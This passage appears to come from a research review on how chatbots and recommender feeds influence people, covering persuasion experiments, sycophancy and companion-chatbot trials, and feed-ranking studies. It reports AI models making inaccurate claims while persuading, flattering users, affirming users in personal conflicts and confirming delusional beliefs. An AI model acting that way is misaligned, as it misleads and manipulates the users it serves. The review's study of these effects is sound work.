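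In a companion study in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 US election. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, a pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters almost 4 points towards Trump, and a pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump voters about 2.3 points towards Harris. Few people changed how they planned to vote. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opponents of a candidate by about 10 points. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that roughly a third of the American effect remained after a month.

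Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and they had agreed to listen. People who encounter a political chatbot in ordinary life can end the conversation. They will also hear opposing arguments, which may be one reason why opinions drift back toward what they were before.

### Persuasive claims and false claims

In the British experiments, the most effective strategy was to give people a lot of facts and evidence. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told models to use one of several strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Telling them to provide information produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling them only to be as persuasive as they could.

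They then checked 466,769 claims using a model that could search the web, and 81% were accurate. Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate under other strategies, but only 62% were when it was told to provide information. In the most persuasive conditions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, about twice the average.

These models do not seem to persuade people by making false claims. When the team instructed one model to make up information, the model became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. More likely, a model makes false claims because it runs out of good evidence when it has to produce 25 claims in one conversation. Lin and colleagues also found inaccurate claims, and chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more of them, even though every chatbot had instructions to stick to facts.

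In the 2026 experiments, participants were barely more likely to think a persuader had lied when more of the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. A rating given at the end of such a conversation would therefore do little to discourage false claims, and people may still remember a false fact after they forget the argument.

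### Why some effects outlast others

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from measuring at different times. A change in belief can be visible after two weeks, down to about 40% of its original size after a month, and nearly gone after ten months, so short and long follow-ups can get different results without contradicting each other.

The topic may matter as well. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 hold personalised conversations with people who believed in conspiracy theories. The conversations weakened those beliefs, and the effect was still there two months later. Most people would welcome this lasting influence, but the method doesn't depend on the conclusion being true. In 2026 Costello and others reported that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

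Perhaps a belief about a specific fact lasts longer than an opinion on a policy. Someone who learns that a piece of evidence for a plot was faked has no obvious reason to stop believing that, while someone with a new opinion on immigration will soon hear opposing arguments. None of these experiments compares the two kinds of belief over the same period.

Repeated conversations could also sustain a change. Suppose each conversation adds 8.8 points and 36% of the accumulated change survives each month. With one conversation a month, the change would settle at about 13.8 points just after each conversation and 5.0 just before the next. With one a week, it would settle at about 42 points just after each conversation. The weekly figure is probably too high, since people are likely to move less each time they hear the same arguments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave open whether repeated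 conversations sustain the effect or build on it.

In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) had Italian adults discuss climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with the same model once a week for four weeks. After each session, participants rated from 1 to 100 how much the conversation had changed their opinion. Researchers can use the dataset, which contains 3,080 conversations from 770 people, to see whether reported changes grow or level off from week to week. It is less suited to measuring persuasion itself, because there is no control conversation and people can't report an influence they don't notice. Only 29% of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final data, and those who stayed for all four weeks may have liked talking to the AI more than those who left.

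A belief can also do lasting damage if someone acts on it before it fades. The donation experiment is a harmless example. Participants were no longer more generous by the follow-up, but the charity had already received their first gifts. A vote, a resignation or an unsuitable loan can also outlast the belief that led to it. If the woman breaks off contact with her brother on the day she gets the answer, it may make little difference that her certainty would have dropped by two thirds within a month. The break may even preserve the belief, because her brother can no longer give his side. For mediated harm, the size of the effect in the first few hours can therefore matter more than how much is left after ten months.

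### Systems that nobody told to persuade

In every persuasion experiment described so far that measured an effect, researchers instructed the AI to change people's minds. The results show what models can do when someone, such as a political campaign, wants them to persuade, but not how often an ordinary assistant changes its users' beliefs.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied something closer to ordinary use in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026). A writing assistant helps people put their thoughts into words and does not argue with them. According to Teng and colleagues' summary, biased assistants still shifted users' attitudes, including those of users warned about the bias. This suggests that AI can influence people without openly trying to persuade them, and that warning them may not protect them. But the researchers chose biased assistants,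 so the experiment does not show how biased commercial assistants are.

Training can make a model more persuasive whether or not anyone intends it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this deliberately by training a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion, then using it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies. This made two open models 2.3 points more persuasive on average and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. OpenAI's training for general use evidently produced a larger difference between two released versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

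Training on user ratings could also make AI more persuasive. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited the AI to short, slow messages, participants rated its arguments about 12 points weaker and enjoyed the conversation about 6 points less. The long messages full of claims were more persuasive and better liked, so training on such ratings would probably favour them, though nobody in the experiment trained a model this way.

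The average change in opinion, which is the usual measure of influence, can miss the effect of a sycophantic assistant. A political chatbot pushes everyone the same way, which shifts the average, but a sycophantic assistant pushes each user further towards the view they already hold. If half of its users start on each side of an issue and all of them move 10 points further towards their own side, the average does not change. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment on personal conflicts by asking each participant how far they were in the right, so movement towards the participant's own side always counted in the same direction.

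## Mood, dependence and relationships after weeks of use

In Cheng and colleagues' study, a single conversation made participants surer that they were in the right. Loneliness, dependence on a chatbot and strained relationships usually take longer to develop, so some researchers now follow people for weeks. The important question for training is whether people gave high ratings to the conversations that came before these outcomes.

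To find out, a study needs a rating from soon after the conversation and an outcome from later on. Not every study has both.

### One conversation with a sycophantic model

Besides the live chats, Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict adapted from a Reddit forum, where other users had judged the person to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either endorsed the person's conduct or agreed with the forum. Compared with the other group, those who read the sycophantic reply rated themselves 62% more in the right in one experiment and 43% more in the other, and were 28% and 21% less willing to repair things. Yet they rated the reply's quality higher, by 0.64 and 0.90 points on a seven-point scale.

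Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. After a non-sycophantic reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. People who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who believed a person had, but the reply changed their judgement just as much.

In these experiments, the replies that people rated higher clearly led to worse outcomes, but the ratings and outcomes were measured in the same session. The size of the effect also depends on the non-sycophantic replies used as the baseline. These disapproved of what the person had done, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, and they found that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

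Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral model, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment, 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to a sycophantic model did not blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral model, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. The two teams measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. But it is unclear how much of the effect Cheng and colleagues found would remain if sycophantic answers were compared with neutral ones instead of critical ones.

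### Three weeks with a sycophantic model

In their main trial, which lasted three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic model, a neutral one, one that challenged the user's views, or no AI. The participants were chosen to match the US population. Those with a model discussed a personal matter with it every other day.

After each session, people who used the sycophantic model rated the conversation as more helpful than people who used the other two models did. They also felt better and more understood. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, even though the model kept no memory of earlier conversations.

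The same people were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people in the neutral group. They averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They did not measurably spend less time with others or feel less understood by them. Their preference for taking personal problems to friends and family rather than to the AI was 0.37 points weaker than in the neutral group.

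Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that feeling easily understood by an AI raises the standard by which people judge each other. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by humans than by the AI. In the sycophantic group this gap was only 0.13 points, and people with smaller gaps tended to be less satisfied. The size of each person's gap was not randomly assigned, so this explanation is less certain than the effect itself. It fits another of the team's experiments, in which 592 people had a single conversation about a problem. Those who talked to the sycophantic model expected that a friend, relative or partner would take more effort to understand them.

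The drop in satisfaction is the best evidence so far that a highly rated style of answer can leave people worse off weeks later, but it is only one modest result. By the rough formula for comparing two averages, detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations takes 400 people per group, and this trial had about 340 if the groups were equal. When a study is slightly too small to detect an effect reliably, statistically significant results tend to overestimate it. The comparison is also with neutral AI, so by itself it cannot show whether sycophancy lowered satisfaction or neutral conversations raised it.

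People may choose sycophancy even after trying the alternatives. In a final experiment, 500 people talked briefly to all three models without knowing which was which, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging model were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

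### A month with a friendlier model

Besides sycophancy, a model can please a user by making jokes, claiming to have feelings and showing interest in the user's life. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested the effects of this relationship-seeking behaviour by varying its strength.

The team trained a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that makes a language model more relationship-seeking when added to the numbers the model uses to represent text internally, and more distant when subtracted. They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B at five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five versions, and to either personal and emotional topics or British politics. Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every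 weekday for four weeks.

The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. Points are on scales from 0 to 100, and health is in standard deviations (SD).

| Measure | When | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | After each session | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | After each session | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | After each session | +0.2 points (not significant) |
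| Mood | After each session | +2.5 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | Weekly | +6.0 points |
| Reliance on the AI | Weekly | +2.7 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | After the month | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | After the month | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | After the month | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Emotional health combines depression, anxiety and general well-being, and social health combines loneliness and social connection. People liked the warm versions more and became more attached to them, but their emotional and social health was no better or worse. The narrow intervals make this a fairly strong null result for the general population, though the comparison is with a colder AI rather than no AI.

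Ratings from the first session also overestimated how much people would like the warm versions later. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at the start, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. They had tired of the warm versions and grown fonder of the cold ones. Even a developer who cared only about lasting appeal would therefore overestimate the appeal of warmth if they collected ratings from single conversations.

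Appeal and attachment both peaked at a warmth strength of about 0.5 and were lower for the warmest version. The team also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. The typical 2025 model scored about 0.3, and scores were trending upwards.

Kirk and colleagues borrowed a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it, and sorted people by whether each rose or fell over the month. They found that 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. Random ups and downs would put about a quarter of people in each of the four possible groups, so this share is not alarming in itself. Comparing versions of the AI is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version rather than a cold one, about one extra person showed this pattern. Wanting more of something that brings no lasting benefit takes up people's time, but the trial did not find that it harmed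 their health.

The topic of conversation gave a different result, with early appeal followed by a very slightly worse outcome. In the first session, people who discussed emotional topics rated the model 3.9 points more likeable than those who discussed politics did. After a month, their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse than the politics group's. It was about the same as that of people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once, while the politics group's was better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that emotional conversations did no direct harm but replaced something more beneficial. People were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so the comparison between them is weaker.

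### Following advice without feeling better

A system can also influence what people do without improving their lives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

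By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. People followed serious advice about as often as trivial advice, and even among those with the most severe problems, 62% followed it. They may still have judged the advice's quality. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice if it came with poor reasons.

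Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on a combined measure of well-being than those who had discussed hobbies. At the follow-up the difference was 0.02, which is consistent with no difference. People who followed the advice about their problem said it had made them feel better, but people who followed a tip about a hobby reported just as much improvement.

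This trial found that following advice is a poor measure of benefit. It did not find that people liked something that later hurt them. A developer who rewarded a model whenever users acted on its suggestions would be rewarding influence that, on average, helped people no more than a chat about gardening. The trial cannot show whether either conversation was better than none, because the control group also talked to an AI. Luettgau and colleagues also removed potentially harmful answers before participants saw them. These made up only 0.09% of answers, but 22 people would otherwise have seen at least one.

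### A companion chatbot compared with word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or, as a control, to play word games, for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

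This is weaker evidence of safety than the null result from Kirk and colleagues. By the rough formula, a trial with about 90 people per group can reliably detect only differences of around 0.4 standard deviations or more, although repeated surveys may have allowed this one to detect smaller differences. It would probably have missed an effect like the one on social satisfaction in the sycophancy trial.

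Among the Replika users, those who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. They also tended to have a stronger desire for company. But the measure of impact included both help and harm, and the study did not randomize how humanlike the chatbot seemed to users. The finding suggests which users a chatbot affects most, but it does not show that the chatbot harms them.

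An earlier trial by Fang and colleagues (2025) had no such control group, according to Guingrich and Graziano. A trial like that can compare ways of using a chatbot, but it can't show whether people would have been less lonely without one. Guingrich and Graziano cite the trial as evidence that people can become unusually attached to companion chatbots.

Other studies suggest that AI companions can reduce loneliness and help people feel heard. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites several, including one by De Freitas and colleagues. Denton and colleagues say in their review that companions can reduce even chronic loneliness in people who already have a moderate social network. These findings are compatible with the null results, because a chatbot may relieve loneliness for an evening without changing how lonely someone is a month later, and it may help some people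 while making no difference on average.

All these trials set a modest amount of use and paid or recruited people to keep to it. Someone who talks to a chatbot for five hours a night has chosen to, usually for a reason. Researchers can't ethically assign people to use chatbots that much, so they have to observe those who already do.

### Why loneliness distorts observational data

Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots, so a survey that finds more loneliness among heavy users doesn't show that chatbots cause it. Suppose that a chatbot has no effect on anyone in a group of 1,000 people, 300 of whom are lonely. Half of the lonely people use it heavily, compared with a tenth of the other 700. There are then 150 heavy users who are lonely and 70 who aren't, so 68% of heavy users are lonely, compared with 19% of everyone else.

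The same problem can make a chatbot look helpful. If people download a companion app in the worst week of their year, most will feel better a month later whatever they do.

Panel studies, which question the same people more than once, remove part of the problem. Researchers can estimate an equation such as

later well-being = a + b × earlier use + c × earlier well-being + error

Here b is the difference in later well-being associated with one extra unit of earlier use, among people who started with the same well-being. In the example above, b would be close to zero, because lonely heavy users would do no worse than equally lonely people who seldom used the chatbot.

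Another method compares each person with themselves, which rules out explanations based on anything about them that stays the same, such as a shy temperament. Neither method rules out explanations based on something that changes between surveys. If a man's wife dies between surveys and he starts talking to a chatbot every night, he will be lonelier and using it more at the next survey, but the chatbot may not have caused any of his loneliness.

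### Companion users over a year

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to fictional characters and other personas, and 439 of them again about a year later. The researchers measured how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them.

None of these directly predicted well-being a year later, once the team had allowed for earlier well-being and later use. There was a small indirect link: people who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and heavy users at that point had lower well-being. Through this route, one standard deviation more use at the start was associated with about 0.03 standard deviations less well-being a year later. The indirect links for companionship and confiding were about 0.02.

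Time spent with other people accounted for most of the link between later chatbot use and well-being. People who used chatbots more at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Chatbots may be displacing human company, or people who lose touch with friends and become unhappy may turn to chatbots afterwards. The second survey measured chatbot use, company and well-being at the same time, so the order of events is unknown.

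In addition, 63% of the panel's members dropped out, and they may have fared better or worse than those who stayed. The study also didn't record how people rated their conversations. The closest measure is whether they kept using the app, and the odds of this were almost twice as high for each extra standard deviation of intensity at the start. Heavy users evidently found something worth returning to, but the study can't show that this lowered their well-being.

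*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied Replika users through their Reddit posts rather than surveys. It compared what they wrote in the year before and the year after they first posted about the app, using similar Reddit users who did not use companion chatbots as a comparison group. The method, called *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among Replika users. For example, if the share of posts about loneliness rose from 4% to 7% among Replika users and from 4% to 5% in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be 2 percentage points.

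Replika users wrote more about grief and about other people, which Yuan and colleagues regard as partly positive, but they also used more language associated with loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The method assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the app. A bereavement that led someone to download Replika would break this assumption, and the increase in writing about grief makes that a real possibility. In interviews, 18 users described a chance to rehearse difficult conversations and a feeling of acceptance, but also over-reliance and withdrawal from others.

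*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) reanalysed a one-time survey of 467 people who used AI for social purposes. People who felt closer to their AI also said it met more of their need for care and belonging, but closeness was only weakly linked to how lonely they were in general. A person might therefore sincerely rate a companion highly for meeting a need in the moment, yet remain as lonely as before.

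### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

The study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues includes ratings from real users but no follow-up. In its main analysis, a model labelled each of 1.5 million conversations for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and the other two severe kinds were rarer. All three were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

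Claude rarely made things up outright in the conversations with a risk of false beliefs. More often, it agreed with what the user already suspected or spoke confidently about things it could not know, especially what other people were thinking. In some relationship conversations, it called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. It gave this kind of advice to the woman who quarrelled with her brother.

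Users gave such conversations an above-average share of thumbs-ups, but these conversations were only known to be risky and had not been proven harmful. In a smaller number of cases, users reported what they had done. The team describes about 50 in which people had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and many regretted it immediately. In about 50 others, people had adopted elaborate false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or lost money because of them. Most still held the beliefs.

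Users asked for a rating later could report that they regret a message, but a user who has broken with his family over an imaginary conspiracy may be just as grateful to the chatbot after a year.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. The models may have changed, or different users may have started leaving ratings.

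### Delusions linked to chatbots

Some of the false beliefs in those records resemble delusions. Users came to believe that they were prophets or that intelligence agencies were following them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED". In most clusters of conversations with a risk of false beliefs, the distortion grew over the conversation as the user added to the story after each sign of agreement.

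A detailed case report can show that a chatbot probably worsened a particular person's condition. Chat logs record what the chatbot said, whether it challenged the user's belief, and whether the user mentioned that belief first. Medical records may show whether the person had been ill before.

Individual cases can't show how often chatbots contribute to delusions. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million. If one in 10,000 people developed delusions each year for reasons unrelated to AI, there would be 80,000 new cases among those users, and many of these people would have discussed their beliefs with the chatbot. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues shows how misleading such cases can be without a comparison. Within three weeks of talking to GPT-4o, about 6% to 8% of participants crossed a screening threshold for depression or anxiety, but the rate was about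 the same whether they had discussed a personal problem or a hobby.

Collections of harmful cases have the same limitation. Ifländer and colleagues cite an analysis by Moore and colleagues, which found that chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of messages in chats with people who had suffered negative outcomes. Sycophancy is therefore a plausible contributor, but we would need the same figure for people who came to no harm to tell whether these users encountered more of it. Chatbots are sycophantic toward other users too. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, 11 models took the user's side in 51% of conflicts in which a Reddit forum had found the user at fault.

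The best available rates count conversations, not cases of illness, and none of these sources gives a rate at which chatbots cause delusions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had severe potential for false beliefs, but most of those may lead to nothing, and one very ill person may account for hundreds of them. About one conversation in 300 contained signs that the user was severely vulnerable, but that figure does not show what happened to the user.

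To estimate how chatbot use affects the rate of psychiatric diagnoses, researchers would have to compare new diagnoses among chatbot users with those among similar people who do not use chatbots. They would also need to know whether the chatbot use or the symptoms came first, since someone in the early stages of mania may sleep less and type more. Lawsuits over deaths can make individual chat logs public, but they do not provide a comparison group.

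### Where ratings and outcomes diverge

Only the randomised studies with both a rating and an outcome can show a divergence directly.

| What people preferred at the time | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic replies over critical ones | Less willing to repair a conflict | Same session |
| A sycophantic model over a neutral one | Less satisfied with social interactions; no detectable change in time spent with others | Three weeks |
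| A warm model over a cold one | More attached to the AI; no detectable change in emotional or social health | Four weeks |
| Emotional topics over politics, at first | Slightly worse emotional health | Four weeks |

The evidence is strongest for an effect on judgement in a conflict, which appeared in three experiments. It is weaker for satisfaction with other people, where it comes from one trial. Higher ratings did not come with lasting gains in any of these comparisons, so a developer cannot assume that what users like at the time also benefits them. The randomised evidence so far suggests that a more likeable model has little or no average effect on loneliness and depression.

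That evidence covers no more than four weeks. The woman in the example became depressed after five months. Only one study here followed individual users' well-being for that long, and it did not ask them to rate their conversations.

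## What experiments on recommender feeds have found

Experiments on feeds have involved more people than experiments on chatbots, and some have lasted longer. Like chatbots, feeds learn from signals that companies record soon after each output.

A feed's ranking score combines predictions of how a viewer will respond to a post, for instance by liking or sharing it. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report that one of China's largest short-video platforms weights these predictions according to its business goals.

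Suppose a feed gives a post 1 point for a like and 5 for a share. A calm post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a share scores 0.15. An angry post with a 6% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a share scores 0.26, so it appears first, even though fewer people would like it.

### Angrier users and more predictable users

A common criticism of engagement ranking is that it makes people angrier, more polarised or less well than another feed would. Lerman gives a reason to expect this, which is that quick emotional reactions are more frequent and consistent than considered judgements. They are therefore easier to predict, and a system trained on behaviour will favour posts that provoke them. To test the criticism, researchers have to randomly assign people to engagement ranking or a specific alternative, then measure their mood and attitudes directly. The result may depend on whether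 the alternative is, for example, a chronological feed or one designed to calm people.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a stronger claim, that ranking for clicks rewards a system for making its users more predictable. Suppose a system offers a man one political article a day, either left-wing or right-wing, and he clicks only if it matches his mood. If he wants each kind on half of days, and the system always offers the same kind, he clicks on 50 days out of 100. If he wants one kind on 90% of days, and the system always offers that kind, he clicks on 90. Turning him into a consistent partisan of either side therefore earns the system 40 more clicks per 100 days.

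This would be rewarded influence. It need not involve anger, because a man who watches only gardening videos is just as easy to serve. As in the example of Bob, the incentive exists only if the system plans far enough ahead, but a system that ranks only by the next click may still change a user by accident.

Evidence for Russell's claim would have to show that people themselves change. A rising click rate is not enough, because the system may have become better at predicting the choices of someone who stayed the same. Researchers could show people the same posts before and after months of use, and check whether the same fixed model predicts their choices better the second time. To show that the reward was responsible, they could compare a system trained on immediate clicks with one trained on clicks over several months.

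None of the experiments described below did this. The closest evidence concerns the premise that consistent partisans are easier to serve. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, cite earlier simulations in which a news recommender was least accurate for users whose views varied from topic to topic. In their own study, 102 people voted articles up or down. The share of upvotes rose over time, and the recommended articles became less politically diverse. But the system updated after every vote, so both results could be entirely due to the system learning what people already liked.

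### Early experiments on Facebook and Instagram

For *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) altered the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users. They reduced the number of either positive or negative posts that people saw (Segelken and Shackford, 2014). Users who saw fewer positive posts for a week used more negative words in their own updates, and those who saw fewer negative posts used more positive words.

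The changes were slight, according to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, and the Pew Research Center noted that even tiny differences are statistically significant with so many participants. Groups of 160,000 people are each large enough to detect a difference of 0.01 standard deviations, by the rough formula for comparing two averages. The team also measured the wording of posts, and people may match their friends' tone without feeling any different. The team selected posts by their emotional content, so it did not compare engagement ranking with an alternative. The study became notorious mainly because users had agreed only to Facebook's terms of service and there was no meaningful outside ethics review.

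During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. In related experiments, they showed users fewer reshared posts, moved posts from like-minded sources down the feed, or removed political advertisements. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as robust null effects on political attitudes, including polarisation.

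The chronological feed substantially changed the political content people saw, and they used the platforms less. A change too small for users to notice therefore can't explain the null result.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Meta's experiment took the algorithm away from people who had already used it, perhaps for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American X users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Beforehand, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

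The table gives the effect of each switch in standard deviations, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
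| Low well-being | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

Switching the algorithm on or off did not change *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. However, switching it on did change people's opinions. For example, the share of people with a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was 7.4 percentage points higher among those who switched to the algorithmic feed.

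Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. The algorithm showed them more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and some users began to follow conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so these activists' posts keep appearing after the algorithm is turned off. By the end of the experiment, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in those of people who had not.

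This explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated than the rest, and they may also have differed in ways nobody measured. Adjusting for the measured differences did not remove the asymmetry. The direction of the change is probably specific to X in 2023. The effect came mainly from Republicans and independents.

The experiment also does not show whether the algorithm was rewarded for the shift in opinion. People used X more with the algorithm on, but they might have done so even if their views had not changed.

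### Feeds designed to reduce hostility

Other experiments change which posts rank highest. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder feeds on X for ten days. Moving posts with partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes up the feed increased affective polarisation, and moving them down decreased it, according to *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026). The decrease was 2.1 degrees on a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

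Stray and colleagues tested five alternatives to the platforms' own rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, from September 2024 to February 2025. Their sample was 9,386 people who kept a browser extension installed for at least a week.

| Ranker | What it did | People | Effect on polarisation (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | 1,312 | Not significant |
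| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar posts | 1,400 | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | 1,391 | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | 1,433 | Not significant |
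| Add News | Inserted stories from 95 credible news sources | 1,444 | −0.044 |

The paper lists another 2,729 people in the control group, which brings the groups to slightly more than its stated total.

Together, the five rankers reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap on the thermometer shrank by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it has grown every two and a half years in the United States over the past four decades. The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party or support for political violence.

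Polarisation was one of ten main outcomes. If none had really changed, ten independent tests at the 5% level would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. The result is more credible because all five estimates pointed the same way and Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of similar size. But only 3,739 people completed the final survey, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the usual feeds.

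The usual signals, such as active time and reported experience, would not have identified the rankers that reduced polarisation. On average, the new rankings lowered active time by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but raised it by 19 on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline was largest for Add News, which also had the largest estimated effect on polarisation. A company that trained its ranking on reported experience would probably have rejected Add News.

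In these experiments, some feeds left people slightly less hostile than the current ones do. This doesn't establish that engagement ranking made people more hostile than a neutral feed would have, and the experiments at Meta and on X that made that comparison had null results.

### A bedtime reminder that kept people awake

A company can also change a feed to help users and get the opposite result. The platform that Luo and colleagues studied recruited 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m. for about a week in 2022, the system gave these videos a small ranking boost in the feeds of a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost ended for each user after one reminder appeared.

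Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. During the campaign, the first group used the app 14.75% more at night and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks later, their night use was still 3.6% higher.

The likely reason is that people's reactions to the reminders became training data. When someone watched a favourite actor say goodnight, the system could use that as evidence of an interest in celebrities. In the following weeks, the treated users' feeds contained a larger share of games, anime and celebrity entertainment, and a smaller share of news and books. Viewing of live broadcasts, which a separate system handles, did not change. Luo and colleagues inferred this explanation from changes in the feeds and could not fully rule out that the videos worked as advertising for the app.

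If the company had counted only how many people saw a reminder, the campaign would have looked like a success. The experiment found more late-night use, but it did not measure sleep or well-being, so it does not show how much harm followed.

The experiment also shows why Russell's claim is hard to test. After the campaign, treated users played a larger share of recommended videos in almost every category. This could mean that users had become easier to predict, but Luo and colleagues attribute it to recommendations that better matched their existing tastes.

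### When one person's feed affects another

A randomised trial relies on one participant's treatment not affecting another's outcome. Statisticians call such an effect *interference*, and it is likely on social media because people read each other's posts. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, found it in data from millions of Facebook users. Rain changed the emotional content of people's posts and of posts by their friends in cities where it was dry.

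Suppose a person's hostility score is

50 + 2 × (1 if their own feed uses engagement ranking, otherwise 0) + 6 × (share of their friends whose feeds use it)

The last term accounts for the angrier posts that people with engagement ranking write and their friends then read. The average score is 58 if everyone has engagement ranking and 50 if nobody does, so the full effect is 8 points.

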